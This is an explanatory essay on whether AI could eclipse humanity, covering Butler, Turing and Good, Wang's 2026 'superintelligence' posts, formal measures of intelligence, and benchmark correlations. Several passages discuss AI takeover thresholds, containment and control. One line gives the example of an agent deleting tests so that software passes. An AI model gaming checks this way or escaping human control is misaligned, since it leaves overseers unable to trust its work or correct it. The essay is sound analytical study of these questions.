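# Could AI surpass humanity in intelligence or influence, and what would it mean to be eclipsed?

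## How the question arose and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work that people do with their minds, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. Since the 1860s writers have asked whether machines could overtake the people who build them. The question combines two claims. The first is that AI could eclipse people in ability, meaning that it outperforms a stated group of people on a stated range of tasks. The second is that AI could eclipse people in influence, meaning that AI systems, rather than people, determine most of the outcomes that people care about. Much of the writing on the subject moves from ability to influence within a sentence or two, but familiar software shows that a system can have one without the other.

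The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, write that version 18 is stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware. On the fastest machines, it searches more than 500 million positions a second. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18 on Elo, the rating scale for chess players, enough to win about 56% of the points in a match between them. No human champion has a chance against it, but players who consult it still choose their own moves, and nothing outside the game depends on what it plays.

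Facebook's news feed is an example of influence without much ability. The software gives each post a score that sets its place in the feed. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reported from internal company documents that, from 2017, the formula counted an emoji reaction as five "likes". If those were the only two signals, a post with 30 emoji reactions (150 points) would rank above a post with 100 likes. The arithmetic is simple, but it helped determine what a vast number of people read. The headline's emphasis on anger is a little misleading, because "love", "sad" and "wow" also got the extra weight, as Nieman Lab (2021) noted. Reason pointed out that users clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week, against 429 million for "angry".

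It is less clear how much such rules change people, rather than just what they see. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) compares what users saw after a January 2018 ranking change with a statistical forecast of what they would have seen without it. The share of political posts in the feed changed immediately and did not revert, but the total number of political posts barely changed. Opinions are harder to change. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment on the social network X, in which researchers randomly assigned active users to either a feed ranked by the platform or a chronological one. Users who switched to the ranked feed moved toward more conservative positions. Those who switched away from it did not move back, partly because they kept following the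 activist accounts they had found there. Neither switch changed which party people supported.

Facebook's engineers picked the number five and could have picked another, so this is far from AI eclipsing humans in influence. Still, no person chose what any particular user saw.

### Butler, Turing and Good

The early texts don't distinguish ability from influence. Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer and later a novelist, wrote *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, which printed it on 13 June 1863 under the pen name Cellarius. He was at least half joking, since he regretted that nobody had yet seen "a fertile union between two steam engines", but his reasoning is fairly orderly. He argued that machines had advanced from the lever to the engines of the Great Eastern, a giant steamship, far faster than any animal or plant had changed,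 and that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes living things. Engineers kept adding self-regulating power, which Butler expected to become for machines what intellect had been for humans. He concluded that, in the course of ages, people would find themselves the inferior race.

Butler argues from human inferiority to human subjection by analogy, saying that man will stand to the machine as the horse and the dog stand to man. He also observes that in 1863 more people every day were spending their working lives tending machines. Only the analogy needs the machines to be superior. A stoker who feeds a boiler serves a thing with no mind, so Butler had described, apparently without noticing, a way for people to become subservient to machines that stay stupid. One can object that the stoker obeys the mill owner and not the boiler, and Butler has no reply to that. He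 does follow the observation to its conclusion, calling for the destruction of every machine and adding that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun.

Butler expected the machines to be kind masters. He reasoned that people look after their horses and cattle because they need them, and that machines would need people to build, fuel and repair them. He saw that people also eat the sheep they need, and answered that machines cannot eat us. The underlying worry remains, because need gives an owner a reason to keep an animal alive and working but no particular reason to consult its wishes. In Butler's text, the dependence also lasts only until machines can reproduce without help, a condition that matters a good deal in later evolutionary arguments.

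Butler returned to the theme in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and a note in NZETC's *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays* connects the letter with the novel's origin. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the theoretical groundwork for the general-purpose computer, cited *Erewhon* when he discussed the question on BBC radio in 1951.

Turing gave two talks, and they do not agree. The first, "Can Digital Computers Think?", was broadcast on 15 May in a series by five computing pioneers. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reconstructs the series from the transcripts. The speakers repeatedly reassured listeners that the new machines were not "electronic brains", and the first of them, Douglas Hartree, said that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Turing argued instead that a digital computer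 can replace any rival design of calculating machine, so if a brain is a sort of machine, a computer with a suitable program will behave like a brain. The premise that a brain is a sort of machine was controversial then and still is, but this is a real argument about ability. Turing was relaxed about influence. Even if machines eclipsed people in ability, people might keep them subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, and the species would merely feel greatly humbled.

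Turing did not mention the power switch in his other talk of about the same date, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), which he gave on a discussion programme called The '51 Society. He said there that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. He concluded that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", but did not explain how they would do so or why nobody would switch them off. He had the makings of a better argument in the May talk, where he remarked that people can give a machine orders without knowing what the consequences will be. He used the point to show that a machine can be original, but it is just as relevant to control, because people have less control over a program whose behaviour they cannot foresee.

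I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes alongside Turing during the Second World War, wrote the definition that later writers adopted. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The comparison group is every individual taken singly, rather than all of humanity working together. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, Good expected such a machine to design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that this would happen before the end of the twentieth century.

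In his best-known sentence, Good calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that man need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat observes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers usually cut this proviso, and the collection of Good's quotations at organism.earth omits it. The omission matters because Good predicted the machine's ability but treated control over it as a further condition that might fail. His remedy is circular, though, because a machine that gives honest advice on how to restrain it is already largely under human control.

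Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be a single machine, under United Nations control, because he feared that several would come into conflict. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In a 1998 biographical note, written in the third person and found among his papers by Barrat, Good said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines. Unlike Turing's reason, this one explains why people who see the danger might go ahead anyway, and it depends more on rivalry between states than on how clever the machine is.

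### Model, training, agent, benchmark, alignment

Good also guessed correctly that the machine would be a very large artificial neural network, and the vocabulary of present-day AI comes from that design.

A model is a large mathematical formula that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. It consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives (x₁, x₂, … xₙ) by weights (w₁, w₂, … wₙ) and adds up the results (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ). It then applies a simple function to the total and passes the result to the units that follow. The weights determine what the model does, and a large model has many billions of them.

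Training sets the model's weights. A program feeds the model an example, measures how far the output falls from the target, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. A language model first learns in this way to predict the next piece of a text. Developers then train it further by rewarding answers and actions that score well with human judges or automatic checks. No programmer writes the resulting skills line by line. Barrat calls such networks "black boxes" because people can see the inputs and outputs but do not understand what happens in between. Researchers have since traced parts of that process, but Turing's remark about giving orders without knowing their consequences describes the situation fairly well.

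An agent is a model that can act. Software connects the model to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and runs it in a loop. The model receives a goal, picks a step, gets the result, and picks another step until the task is finished. A person using a plain chatbot reads the answer and decides what to do about it, but an agent may act without a person making that decision. This makes agents more important than chatbots to any argument about influence.

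A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, used to compare models with each other and with humans. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, has been used as one. A benchmark score is evidence of ability on similar tasks, but not of influence. For example, the chess program Stockfish would top any chess benchmark, but it has little influence over human affairs.

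Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues in practice and what people want it to pursue. The word also refers to research on achieving that match. If a programmer asks an agent to make some software pass its tests and the agent deletes the tests, the agent is capable but misaligned. Control is people's ability to correct, stop or redirect a system, whatever it pursues. Good's word "docile" doesn't distinguish between alignment and control, but a badly aligned model is still under control if it runs on a computer that someone can unplug.

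### The question in November 2026

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a post on X titled, according to NDTV, "Superintelligence is arriving". Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, and Wang compared AI with the best humans in each field. Two days earlier, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude.

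Wang built his case on that proof. He called the hypothesis perhaps the most demanding problem people have ever devised. He argued that AI research is much less demanding, so models will be able to automate it and improve themselves, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In his view, "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation" still keep AI from surpassing people in every field. Business Today reports that he traced the change to December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 began to ace the AIME, and that he thought the next two years were spent closing such practical gaps.

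Like Turing, Wang moves quickly from machines' greater ability to humanity's loss of control, but his argument has some merit. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as expecting nearly every field to speed up "beyond what humans can understand or monitor". If people can't follow what is happening, they can't correct it, so they could lose control through speed alone, even if no machine wanted to take it. The rest of his argument relies on his finding it "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control over unconstrained self-improvement, or over a system "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

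Butler thought machine supremacy was a question of time, and Turing thought people should expect it, but Wang wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". A handover is something people do, so they can decline to do it. He called it lazy to think that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only open problem, and he asked for technology that gives all humans more agency. In a second post the next day, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces, he insisted that "this path is not inevitable". He also said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all laboratories to spend the vast majority of their computing power on serving customers rather than on recursive self-improvement.

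Critics asked what Wang would do differently. He wrote that the industry would probably have to leave its "default path", but The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* remarked that he did not say whether Meta was on it. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, largely agreed with the post but complained that it offered no alternative. He proposed stopping the training of new frontier models at once and negotiating a deal with China to make the halt international. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejected the premise, writing that no superintelligence is coming and that the danger lies in the people who own the software. Her denial is hard to maintain after the Riemann proof, but her point about owners does not depend on it. That point repeats the earlier objection about the stoker and the mill owner, that what looks like the influence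 of machines may be the influence of the few people who run them.

Wang's forecast also assumes that intelligence can be placed on a single scale. He ranks proving a theorem, running a laboratory and designing a weapon by intellectual difficulty alone, and infers that a system that has managed the hardest is intelligent enough for everything below it. The phrase "1000x smarter" likewise makes sense only if a person and a machine can be placed on the same scale.

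## Whether intelligence can be ranked on one scale

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) calls Wang's assumption the linear model of intelligence. On this model, every intelligent being, whether a bat, a person or a chess program, has a place on one line from less intelligent to more. Much familiar talk relies on this model. "Human level" refers to a point on the line. Narrow AI, which can do only one kind of task, lies below that point, and superintelligence well above it. Forecasters plot intelligence against time, and Good's intelligence explosion would appear as a steep upward turn in such a curve.

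Ranking minds by intelligence requires only an order, like the finishing places in a race. Calling one mind "1000x smarter" than another also requires a unit and a zero point, as length in metres has. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that existing measures of intelligence have neither. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who scores 4, and the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. So even if everyone agreed on the ranking, the shape of a graph of AI's intelligence over time would remain unsettled, because the same progress can look explosive on one scale and steady on another.

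### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made the best formal attempt to give the line a definite meaning. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and found a common core in them, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote a formula for the intelligence, Υ (upsilon), of any agent:

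Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which takes in the agent's action and returns an observation and a reward. Chess is one environment. Another is a game with two buttons that pays the agent whenever it switches buttons.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
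- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on some chosen reference computer. Simple environments have short programs.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

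The environments have to be weighted unequally, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. IQ tests rely on it too. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10 if the rule is "add two", but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then 58. Test-setters mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

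The measure gives sensible results in easy cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so the measure gives it very little weight, and Deep Blue fails in nearly every other environment, including trivial ones. A crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter don't know how a human would score, but they suspect that people might not do very well compared with some learning algorithms, because human brains specialise in processing input from the human senses.

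Nobody can compute the score exactly. To be certain of K for an environment, one would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those programs run forever, and there is no general method for identifying them. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition does not also have to work as a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern at all. No set of tests can check for every pattern, but tests for randomness are still useful. Similarly, one could estimate an agent's score from a sample of environments.

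The choice of reference computer causes more trouble. An environment that takes a short program to describe on one computer may take a long one on another. The difference in length is at most the length of a translator between the two computers. It matters here because each extra bit halves an environment's weight, though mathematicians can ignore it for many purposes. A 20-bit translator can change the relative weights of two environments about a millionfold, enough to reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter admit that rankings can change, though they expect small effects if the reference computer is simple and the agents are highly capable.

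Eight years later Hutter helped to prove how large the effects can be. For any agent that a computer could run, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a reference computer on which that agent scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Even an agent that does nothing can score near the maximum. The reference computer gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent being tested copies the favoured one, and gives no reward after the first departure. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". They agree that such a computer is contrived, but nobody has found a principled test for a natural one. Requiring a short translator to some trusted computer still leaves someone to choose the trusted computer.

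*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to an earlier step, the appeal to Occam's razor, though it accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments. The objection seems right to the extent that preferring simple explanations helps only where such explanations tend to be true. A measure that relies on Occam's razor might give little credit to an agent that excels in the complicated environments people live in.

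### Chollet's alternative

François Chollet, an AI researcher, begins from the complaint that developers can buy skill. With enough training data or enough built-in knowledge, a system can reach any level at a task known in advance, and its score will say little about how it would handle a new one. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Leaving out an average over possible courses of training, each task contributes:

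value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Skill is the level the system reaches on the task, and value is how much the tester cares about reaching it. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of a good solution the system could not get from its starting knowledge plus the simplest program that handles the training examples. Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. The system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over a chosen range of tasks.

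Suppose two learners reach the same skill (1) on a task of value 1 and generalisation difficulty 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.3 units of experience and the second needs 0.5. The task adds 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5 to the first learner's score and 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1 to the second's, although an ordinary benchmark would score them equally. A chess program that plays perfectly from the start shows no intelligence on this definition, because it has learned nothing, and any intelligence involved belongs to the process that produced it.

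Chollet does not claim an absolute scale. His formula uses the same kind of uncomputable program length as Legg and Hutter's, and he acknowledges that the tester chooses the range of tasks and their values. He rejects their attempt to leave the human point of view behind, and compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so fitness tests would show a general factor, yet the fittest person alive could not survive on Venus or in the open ocean. He thinks human thought is general in the same limited way. For example, people are good at finding a short route between points on a flat map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb.

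*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) turns Chollet's definition into a test. It puts a person or an AI into a small unfamiliar environment, counts the actions each needs to solve it on first contact, and judges the AI against the human count. This count replaces separate measures of data, time, computing power and risk, a choice the designers call opinionated. An AI is therefore not penalized for computing for hours between moves. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues more broadly that a definition so closely tied to one class of abstract puzzles may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. Chollet's definition also leaves out how skilled an AI eventually becomes, which matters for whether it could eclipse people. An AI might need a thousand times more practice than a person and still end up far better, if its developers can pay for the practice.

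### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, both philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, think that no repair of this sort can save the linear model. They argue that the human standard shifts, because people regarded chess as a height of intelligence until machines mastered it, then decided that it had never required much. They also consider the standard unprincipled, since apes presumably have general intelligence even though they spell poorly, and could equally be chosen as the standard. People have a tiny working memory and are slow at arithmetic, and a list of tasks drawn up by people will tend to play down such weaknesses.

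They also call the standard vague. To give a machine and a person one score each, somebody has to divide mental work into types of task and decide how much each type counts. For any way of doing this, another equally plausible way will give a very different answer. The invented scores below, out of 100, show how easily this happens.

| | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 95 |
| Coding | 60 | 90 |
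| Physical handling | 90 | 20 |
| Long projects | 80 | 50 |
| Average with equal weights | 72.5 | 63.75 |
| Average with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 65 | 81 |

With equal weights, the person leads by almost nine points. With the second set of weights, the AI earns 38 points for mathematics, 36 for coding, 2 for handling and 5 for long projects, and it leads by 16. If mathematics and coding have equal weights, and handling and long projects also have equal weights, the AI leads when mathematics and coding together carry more than about 61% of the total. A software company might reasonably give them more weight than that and a nursing home less, and no further fact about the person or the AI would show which of the two had chosen correctly.

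A strict rule that avoids weights would put one party ahead only if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. Under that rule neither is ahead here, since the AI is worse at handling and the person is worse at mathematics. Leike and Hutter proved that over all computable environments, the rule never puts any agent ahead of any other. Wherever two agents first act differently, one environment can reward the first agent's choice forever and the second's never, and another can do the opposite, so the rule can rank agents only after someone has shortened the list of tasks.

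Chilson and Schwitzgebel see a deeper problem behind these, which is that general intelligence may not be a single thing. Recognizing the objects in a cluttered room and solving a verbal puzzle both take very complex processing, but it is far from clear that they draw on a common capacity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because there are a great many possible goals and environments, their nonlinear model describes a mind by a long profile of strengths and weaknesses, with no single correct way to reduce it to one number.

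They expect AI's profile of abilities to be strange, meaning unlike a human's. A strange intelligence is superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, and even within one area it may combine brilliant answers with mistakes that few people would make. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls such systems savant systems and counts chatbots among them. Schneider points out that a chatbot would have to become worse at many things to match a normal human. An AI may therefore never pass through a recognisably human stage, and people waiting for one as a warning could be caught off guard.

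Psychologists trust IQ tests because people's scores correlate with their other abilities. Language models can score above the human average, but the correlation in humans doesn't guarantee that these models have the same abilities. Failures need the same caution. Image-recognition software can mislabel photographs that researchers have altered in ways people cannot see. An experiment cited by Chilson and Schwitzgebel found that the software was responding consistently to real features of the images that human eyes miss, though critics had taken the earlier errors as proof that it understands nothing. People fall for optical illusions, and we don't take this as evidence that they lack general intelligence.

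The argument about weights seems to me decisive for mixed profiles like the one in the table, but it doesn't show that profiles must stay mixed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as their architecture differs from that of AI. This is a forecast about engineering, and the nonlinear model would still be true if AI overtook people on every line of the table. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also concede that a single number loses a lot of information only to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated, which researchers can measure.

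### Benchmark scores move together

AI benchmark scores are strongly correlated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Because of these correlations, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale, so that a model scores high by doing well on benchmarks where other models do poorly.

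In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested how well a single number summarizes and predicts AI models' benchmark scores. The study used 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The best single weighted sum of the scores captured 79.4% of their variation. Zhu then hid the scores on each of four benchmarks that imitate paid or practical work, in turn, and predicted them from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. A three-factor version accounted for 81%, but lost this small advantage under some statistical methods. Because the eleven always included the other three work benchmarks, the result does not show that academic tests alone would predict practical ones.

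This is high by human standards. The general factor in human test scores, which psychologists call *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a factor that accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 language models on ten benchmarks, but the scores came from the same leaderboard that Zhu used, so this result is not independent of Zhu's.

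AI models' scores on different tests rise together partly for mundane reasons. Krakauer notes that each AI model is an improved version of the last, unlike people taking an IQ test. Newer models generally do better than older ones on every test, which by itself makes the scores rise together. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers work to raise scores on well-known benchmarks. Krakauer reports that the main factor's share fell from 92% to 64% when models specialised in reasoning arrived in late 2024, but those figures come from eight and four models respectively, too few to be strong evidence.

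*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample, more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. It compared six possible structures for the scores and adopted one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose very consistently with model size, which is good evidence that it is more than noise. The paper also found that progress on one benchmark could go with worse results on another, which a single total hides.

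Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two ways a strong general factor can arise, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability drives all the scores, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to raise each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI took a weak second factor as slight evidence for the contingent case. This factor distinguished models, mostly versions of Anthropic's Claude, that were good at acting as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. If later versions of Claude overcame the weakness in mathematics, that would fit both explanations, since Anthropic may have worked on mathematics directly or improved it along with everything else.

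Even a perfect correlation among AI models' scores, though, would not help much in comparing AI with people. Suppose an older model scored exactly half as high as the AI in the table on every task: 47.5, 45, 10 and 25. One number per model would then fully describe the two models' scores and rank them correctly on every task. But whether the person ranks above or below the newer model would still depend on how much weight each task gets.

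The same problem appears in real data. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, added human test-takers to the benchmark data. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the reverse. A single index can't rank people above those models on one test and below them on the other. A version with four separate abilities predicted left-out scores far better. In late August 2026 it placed the best models above every group of humans on scientific knowledge and below human experts on the puzzles. The details are uncertain because only 6% of the possible scores existed and the researchers had to build in assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. But the two opposite rankings appear in the raw scores.

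The correlations support ranking today's AI models on a rough single scale for the sort of work that benchmarks cover, but they do not place people on that scale.

### Danger without a definition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would kill everyone, think this debate matters less than it seems. In the book's online supplement, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, they write that someone caught in a forest fire burns whether or not they understand the chemistry. They use "intelligence" as a label for something people have observed but do not yet understand well, which is whatever in human brains lets people, but not chimpanzees, build particle accelerators and develop drugs. If an AI did research thousands of times faster than the best scientists, its effects would be enormous even if a philosopher could show that it was not truly intelligent.

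*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025) also answers the complaint about vagueness. It avoids the phrase "human-level" because the phrase could mean several things, and observes that there was no exact day on which computers began to play human-level chess. But they had clearly passed that level by the time one could easily beat the world champion, so a blurred border can still have clear cases on either side.

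This is a good reply to anyone who infers that AI is safe because intelligence lacks a definition. Having uneven abilities doesn't make an AI safe either, since a few abilities may be enough to do great harm. An AI that scored 95 at breaking into computer networks and 20 at handling objects could be very dangerous even if its equally weighted average were lower than a person's.

The reply is less successful as support for the linear model. Everyone can recognise a fire by its heat, but to recognise a dangerous AI in advance, we need to know which abilities make it dangerous. "Whatever lets humans do all this" could be one ability or several that happen to occur together in people. If it is several, an AI could be able to prove theorems but not to run a long campaign. Yudkowsky and Soares define smarter-than-human AI as AI that would beat the most competent humans in "a fair comparison across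 a wide range of tricky tasks". If an AI wins at nearly all of the tasks, it hardly matters how they are weighted, but if it wins at only some, the result depends on the weights, which the word "fair" doesn't specify.

### Claims that need no single scale

Much of the debate about eclipse doesn't depend on ranking intelligence on a single scale. Claims about single tasks don't need one, since Stockfish beats every human at chess however intelligence is defined. Nor do claims that an AI beats people at everything on a stated list. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine takes this form, and so does the definition of superintelligence, although the word "virtually" makes it less precise. Overall comparisons also make sense if the speaker states the purpose or how much each ability counts. For example, "For a software company's work, this AI is more useful than that person" is a meaningful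 claim, and it is true of the pair in the table if mathematics and coding are weighted heavily enough.

Curves are still meaningful if the vertical axis measures something definite, such as the cost of a correct answer or the share of a fixed set of projects that a client would accept. The Epoch index is still useful for comparing AI models, though equal steps on it may not be equal gains in ability.

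Without the linear model, Wang's inference from the Riemann proof to every other field is much weaker, because he needs evidence that skill at proving theorems comes with skill at running a laboratory. The benchmark correlations provide some evidence for work done on a computer, but very little for work with physical objects. His "1000x smarter" also has no clear meaning until he names a task and a unit, such as designing a thousand times as many experiments per day.

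The intelligence explosion that Good described does not require intelligence to be ranked on one scale. Its feedback needs growth only in the ability to design better AI, which researchers can measure by how quickly each generation of systems produces a better successor. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that intelligence cannot grow exponentially without a linear order, but this does not rule out that feedback. The successors would not necessarily also improve at persuasion, strategy or repairing their own power supply.

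## Smarter than one person, or than all of humanity

Even with an agreed list of tasks, "smarter than humans" is vague unless we specify which humans. Most adults cannot read a chest X-ray, so a mediocre X-ray program outperforms a typical adult. A program has to be excellent to outperform the best radiologist, and even then it does worse than a hospital, where specialists catch one another's mistakes. Humanity as a whole is even harder to outperform, because it also includes the people who invent the scanners.

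In *Superintelligence* (2014), which supplied much of the field's vocabulary, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as far better than humans at almost every kind of mental work. The definition leaves open which humans he means, but he later specifies the best current human minds. He also sets two fixed baselines for tracking how fast AI improves. A system reaches the human baseline when it matches a representative adult who has the information and tools available in a developed country. It reaches the civilisation baseline when it matches the combined intellectual ability of present-day humanity. The abilities of every laboratory and government fall between these baselines, so two people who agree that AI will soon "pass human level" may still disagree widely about how capable it will be.

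Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) draw the lines elsewhere in *From AGI to ASI*. The group, mostly at Google DeepMind, includes Legg and Hutter but uses their measure only as loose support for the idea of a continuum. It defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as one that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks. The paper's example is tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years, roughly the effort of a large corporation or an entire research field. The AI must reliably beat them in about a year, though even 10,000 experts would put in 100,000 person-years of work.

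The imaginary experts may use only the technology and culture of 2010. Without such a limit, the standard would keep rising as better tools made people more capable, and in the extreme case people could match any superintelligence by first building one. Nobody can run the test in practice, because no one will confine 10,000 experts to 2010 computers as a control group. Real experts would also coordinate less well than the imaginary ones, so the standard is higher than what any actual corporation can do.

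Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which an AI is superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They set it aside partly because the name could wrongly suggest that people would have no role. Even if people could add no useful thinking, someone would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

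In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a much stronger system, one that does essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. He compares it to a large collection of top experts combined, but this conflates how much a system knows with how much time it has to work. One mind that knows as much as each of a thousand specialists still has only its own working hours, while the specialists have a thousand times as many.

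| Comparison group | Bostrom | Genewein and colleagues | Keep the Future Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical adult | Human baseline | AGI | Human-competitive AI, or "weak" AGI |
| The best expert in each field | Superintelligence, if far above them | Between AGI and superintelligence | Full AGI |
| A large, coordinated group of experts | No separate term | Superintelligence, if above them | No separate term |
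| Humanity's combined ability | Civilisation baseline; strong superintelligence, if far above it | No separate term | Superintelligence, if far above it |

### Which threshold is dangerous

Some writers on AI risk think "superintelligence" has become too weak a term, because people now apply it to systems that merely beat most programmers at some coding tasks. In online discussions they have proposed "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI far smarter than all of humanity. They want to mark the point at which AI becomes dangerous in itself. Developers might manage to contain an AI somewhat smarter than any one person, since many people would be working against it with the help of other software, but nobody could count on containing a system that outthinks all of humanity together.

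Critics of the term reply that whether an AI can overwhelm humanity depends partly on how people defend themselves. People never pool all their abilities against one opponent. Suppose humanity's combined ability is 100 and people put 5 of it into stopping a particular system. A system with an ability of 6 could win while remaining far below humanity's combined ability. Individual conquerors have come to rule much of the known world with only narrow advantages over the people around them. Some critics therefore prefer "takeover-capable AI", which names the danger without specifying how smart the system has to be.

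Another proposal puts the threshold at independence, the point at which an AI could obtain its own energy and hardware without human help. Butler's machines had not reached it. This threshold also depends on circumstances, since a program that controls a factory needs less ingenuity to become independent than one that controls a chat window. An AI that people cannot control also differs from one that could build such an AI if it had enough computing power, because people can still guard against the second by denying it that computing power.

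The critics seem right that danger doesn't begin at either of Bostrom's baselines. But the original proposal still has a point. Better defences can raise the level of ability at which an AI becomes dangerous, though they become less reliable the further the AI exceeds humanity's combined ability.

### Speed, number and quality

Bostrom describes three ways a system could become superintelligent. It could do everything a human mind does but much faster, combine a great many lesser minds, or think better. An AI might do all three, but each way has different limits.

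A mind that ran 100 times faster than a person would get through a 2,000-hour working year in 20 hours. That would be an enormous advantage in writing software, but it would help much less in growing bacteria, because thinking faster doesn't make them divide faster.

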